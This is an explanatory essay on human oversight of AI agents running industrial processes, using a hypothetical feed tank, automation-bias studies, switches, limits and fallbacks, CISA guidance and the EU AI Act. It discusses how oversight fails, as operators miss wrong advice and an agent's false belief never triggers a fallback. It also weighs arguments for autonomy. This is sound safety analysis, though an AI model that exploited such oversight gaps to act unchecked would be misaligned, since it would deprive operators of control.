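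The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this job is harder than it looks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which includes taking over when something unexpected happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and a current picture of the process, which operators build up by controlling it. Someone who has only been watching needs time to form that picture, and usually has none to spare. People are also poor at watching, because their attention to a screen on which little happens fades within about half an hour. Operators get less practice when the automation works better, so Bainbridge concluded that the operators of the most successful systems may need the most training.

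Suppose the feed-tank agent needs correcting once in 10,000 decisions. At 288 decisions a day, that is about once every 35 days. If five crews share the shifts, each crew needs to correct it about twice a year.

The same worry has returned with language models. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, Bye (2026) asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight, and whether people who have only ever monitored a plant will be able to intervene. Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", randomly mixing bad advice with good so that operators have to stay alert. A plant could try this in a training simulator, where the bad advice can't do any damage.

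A less drastic option is to keep operators planning. GridOptions, one of the first AI advice tools in a grid control room, offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines over the next 24 hours and leaves the operator in full control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) suggests that operators would keep learning if they could enter their own plans and compare them with the recommended ones.

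### Do people notice wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Few experiments have measured it in control rooms with AI advice. One of the closest is *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), which put 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. It split them into four groups of 23. One group had the basic controls, another had a system that filtered out minor alarms, a third also had procedures on screen, and the last had all of this plus AI advice. In the hardest of three scenarios, participants faced a flood of alarms and had to keep the reactor running without overheating for 18 minutes.

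All three scenarios involved faults in the plant, not in the advice, so the study tests whether advice helps people but not whether they notice when it is wrong. Amazu and colleagues also searched the control system's log for behaviour that predicts whether an operator will recover the plant, such as the time before the first response, and found some useful predictors. Managers could use similar signs to notice that a supervisor has stopped following the process.

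*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An agent that has run a tank well for months would build at least as much trust as those ten correct suggestions.

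Other evidence suggests that experts do better than this at their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker in the three that gave experts a task from their own job, and all four studies without the bias also did this. Control-room operators have a lot at stake, so results from online workers probably overstate how readily operators would accept a bad command. But the radiologists were also experts at a familiar task, and even the very experienced ones did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

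Whether people find out that the advice was wrong seems to matter a lot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked repeatedly with an AI adviser. They learned how far to trust it only when they were told the right answer afterwards. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded them as well as one that had always been right. Plant operators often get no such feedback. If the agent misjudges the level by a metre at mid-tank, nothing happens, and the operator has no reason to trust it less. Bye's planted errors would be more useful if the software revealed each one afterwards.

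Accuracy alone may not change trust either. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 30 people an agent of high, medium or low accuracy to help them diagnose anomalies. The agent's accuracy affected how well people did but had no significant effect on how much they trusted it. With about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

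Explanations are a popular remedy, and they improve average results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, and some participants also saw explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of data.

| Display | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right response overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Advice, breakdown and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

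The fuller display made people more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. Per 100 decisions, they followed about seven more correct recommendations and about two more wrong ones. That is a net improvement if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but at the feed tank, rejecting good advice loses a little production, while accepting bad advice can flood the site.

An operator's screen should also make it as easy to reject a command as to approve one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort. The screen also shouldn't ask for approval every five minutes, because an operator can't think properly about 96 routine approvals in an eight-hour shift.

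Plants could measure how well operators catch these errors before relying on them to do so. Researchers quoted in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) argue for testing people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. In a simulator like Amazu's, that would mean giving real operators confident advice from an agent that is reading a stuck transmitter, and counting how many notice the error.

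### Switches, limits and fallbacks

Automatic safeguards don't get bored, but they differ in what they know.

| Error at the feed tank | High-level switch with its own sensor | Inflow limit of 50 m³/h | Fallback that matches inflow to the outflow meter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transmitter stuck, and outflow meter reads 60 instead of 40 m³/h | Closes its valve at 7 m | Slows the rise to 1 m an hour | Feeds 60 m³/h, so the tank keeps filling |
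| Liquid 20% lighter than the transmitter assumes | Closes its valve at 7 m, if density doesn't affect the switch | Slows the rise | Stops the rise, if something triggers it |
| Agent acts on an old reading | Closes its valve at 7 m | Slows the rise | Stops the rise once software notices the mismatch |
| Agent lets the tank run empty | No effect | No effect | Holds the level, if something triggers it in time |

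The switch is part of a safety instrumented system and is the only one of these safeguards with its own information about the level, so it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. But it responds to a single condition, and only at the last moment. It can also fail unnoticed, as the one at Buncefield did, so staff have to test it.

A safety system also gives less protection if the agent relies on it often. The earlier estimate of one overflow in a thousand years was based on level control failing once in ten years. If the agent instead drives the level up to the switch once a year, the tank overflows about once a century. Staff should treat every trip as evidence that the agent's process model was wrong, even if nothing spilled.

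Bye concludes that the claim that a nuclear plant is safe can rest on a conventional safety system installed alongside the AI. This works best if the AI has few inputs and outputs and no hidden links to other equipment, so that engineers can test it for one purpose. Bye does not think AI is ready for use in the safety loop itself, which shuts the plant down in an emergency.

A fixed limit on commands contains no information about the tank at all. It blocks absurd commands, such as an inflow of 600 m³/h after a slip in units, but it allows 60 m³/h whether the level is 4 m or 7.5 m. It can still buy time. With the tank at 4.0 m and 40 m³/h flowing out, the number of hours until it overflows at the maximum inflow is

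time = 10 × (8 − 4) / (limit − 40)

Limiting inflow to 80 m³/h leaves one hour before the tank overflows, a limit of 50 leaves four hours, and a limit of 45 leaves eight. With a limit of 45, a worker who measured the level by hand every four hours would find the error in time, even if every instrument was wrong. But that limit would also keep inflow from rising enough to meet high demand. If demand raised the outflow to 70 m³/h, the tank would run empty in a little over an hour and a half.

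A fallback hands control to a simpler controller or to a person. It removes errors that exist only in the agent's notes or memory, because a conventional controller doesn't rely on summaries or earlier diagnoses. But it can't correct a wrong sensor reading. An ordinary level controller with a target of 5 m and a transmitter stuck at 4.0 m would also keep adding liquid. The fallback at the feed tank avoids this by ignoring the level reading, but then it depends on the outflow meter. A fallback also needs a trigger, and an agent with a consistent false belief may never activate it.

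### Harm while every value stays within its limits

Most limits apply to one measured value at one moment, but harm can depend on how values combine, what has built up over hours, or something that nobody measures. In 2003, FirstEnergy's power lines sagged into trees while within their rated loads, which didn't account for the height of the trees.

Unreacted material can build up unnoticed in a reactor even when the feed rate and temperature are within their limits. A hypothetical reactor receives 100 kg of an ingredient an hour, below its limit of 120 kg, and normally uses it up as it arrives. One morning the temperature is 40°C, within the permitted range of 35°C to 80°C but so low that the reaction uses only 20 kg an hour. After five hours the reactor holds 400 kg of unreacted material. If the reactor then warms up, all of that material can react at once and release heat faster than the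 cooling system can remove it.

No alarm would sound during those five hours. An alarm would catch the problem only if engineers had anticipated it and set a limit on the calculated amount of unreacted material. STPA can help because it doesn't depend on a reading crossing a limit.

### What CISA and its partners advise

CISA and its partner agencies say in their voluntary December 2025 guidance that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because it may not be reliable enough and can produce fabricated information.

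Deciding what counts as a safety decision is difficult. CISA uses "safety" to mean functional safety, the protection of people and property from the physical process. By that definition, setting the inflow between 3 m and 5 m to keep production steady is an ordinary control decision. Cutting the feed at 6.5 m is also ordinary if a tested switch will stop it at 7 m. If there is no switch, or nobody has tested it, the agent's command is all that prevents an overflow, so it is a safety decision regardless of its label in the plant's documents.

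A comparison from Bye helps explain the agencies' caution. AI developers may be pleased with 94% accuracy, but nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million decisions, engineers would need to observe about three million decisions without a failure. At 288 decisions a day, this would take 28 years, and they would have to start again whenever the vendor changed the model. Simulation is faster, but it covers only the situations that somebody put into the simulator.

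When AI controls equipment, CISA advises owners to limit what it does without human involvement, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It suggests training staff to check the AI's output against alternative sensors, including their own senses, and practising what to do when the output is wrong. It also advises setting thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control. The advice about senses fits the accident record. In Marshall, for example, people smelled the oil hours before control centre staff believed there was a leak.

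To keep attackers out, CISA prefers designs that push data out of the plant network, ideally one way and through a buffer where staff can audit it. These designs can delay the data, and CISA also warns that AI systems may not meet the plant's timing requirements. Suppose the feed tank's data leave every five minutes and spend two minutes in the buffer. Just before each new batch arrives, the agent's latest reading is seven minutes old. If the level is rising by 2 m an hour, that reading is off by 0.23 m, and at 4 m an hour it is off by 0.47 m. The earlier rule that rejects commands based on readings more than 100 seconds old would reject every command, because each reading is at least two minutes old when it reaches the agent.

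Faster transfers would shorten the delay, but with a strictly one-way link the agent still couldn't ask for a fresh reading or send a command back. One-way export therefore suits an agent that monitors or advises, but an agent that changes setpoints needs an inbound connection, which the plant has to defend. In either case, the data should include a counter that goes up with every message. Otherwise a stopped link looks the same as a plant where nothing is happening, and FirstEnergy's operators lost an hour to that kind of confusion.

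### The case for more autonomy

People who favour more autonomy argue that human review can make a good system worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that researchers usually compare people who have AI advice with people who don't, but should also compare them with the AI alone. Reviewers rarely know when the AI is wrong, so many of their corrections are mistakes.

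In the same experiment on explanations, participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, across all displays. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, but participants responded correctly in only 62% to 67% of trials. Overriding a correct automatic action had more serious consequences at Three Mile Island, where the emergency pumps started by themselves and the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left them running.

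There are also economic reasons to automate. Operations and maintenance make up about two-thirds of the operating costs of existing nuclear plants, according to *Socio‐Technical Risk‐Informed AI‐Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST‐RATE)*, which also lists a lighter mental load on operators among the benefits of automation. Some learned controllers have done well in narrow jobs. Bye recalls a machine-learning controller, presented at a US regulatory conference in 2024, that worked perfectly once trained to regulate the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a PID controller would not work.

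These examples support automation more than they support language model agents. The pumps at Three Mile Island followed a fixed rule, and the tank controller was a confined system that engineers could test for one task. The override figures also count every mistake equally. Participants rejected about twice as many good recommendations as bad ones, so their review did more good than harm if accepting a bad recommendation was more than about twice as harmful as rejecting a good one. In a chemical plant, it is usually far more harmful than that. The participants also lacked a supervisor's main advantages, a telephone and a colleague in the field.

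The case for autonomy is much stronger where the worst outcome is mild. Bye suggests that full autonomy might be acceptable for a nuclear battery in a satellite or a remote plant deep underground, but expects ordinary industrial plants to keep some human oversight. By the same reasoning, an agent could have wide authority over a water tank that overflows into a drain, but very little if the same tank held petrol.

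### Standards and law

Safety engineers have few AI standards to work with. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for process plants. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against AI-based fault correction above the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TS 22440 deals specifically with AI and functional safety. CISA found in late 2025 that international AI standards mostly suited office IT, and that AI systems might not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require.

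Nuclear regulators have become more open to discussing AI. Bye writes that nobody in the industry would mention it three years ago, but a session at the US regulator's conference in March 2026 discussed how it might redefine operational boundaries. In Bye's view, the safety requirements stay the same whatever technology is used. On the North American grid, NERC requires certified operators at the real-time desks of control centres, which rules out an unattended desk but not an agent that advises the operator.

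The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Standards bodies published the one on quality management in October and are still working on the rest.

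The high-risk category doesn't cover the feed tank, because chemical plants aren't on its list of infrastructure. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the category covers a grid system only if the system directly protects against physical harm or damage and its user is an officially designated "critical entity". AI that looks for anomalies in grid stability is covered, but AI that forecasts demand to optimise the grid is not if other systems handle safety.

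Under that draft, an AI program that watches for an agent's mistakes could face stricter rules than the agent itself. The amended definition of a safety component, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so a regulator might still count a grid-dispatching agent as one. But lawmakers rewrote the definition to keep the category small because, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the old wording risked labelling too many systems high-risk.

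Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI safety components in machines, and that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law. Infrastructure systems in use before December 2027 are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. A plant that replaces its agent's language model after that date may have to find out whether the replacement counts as a significant design change.
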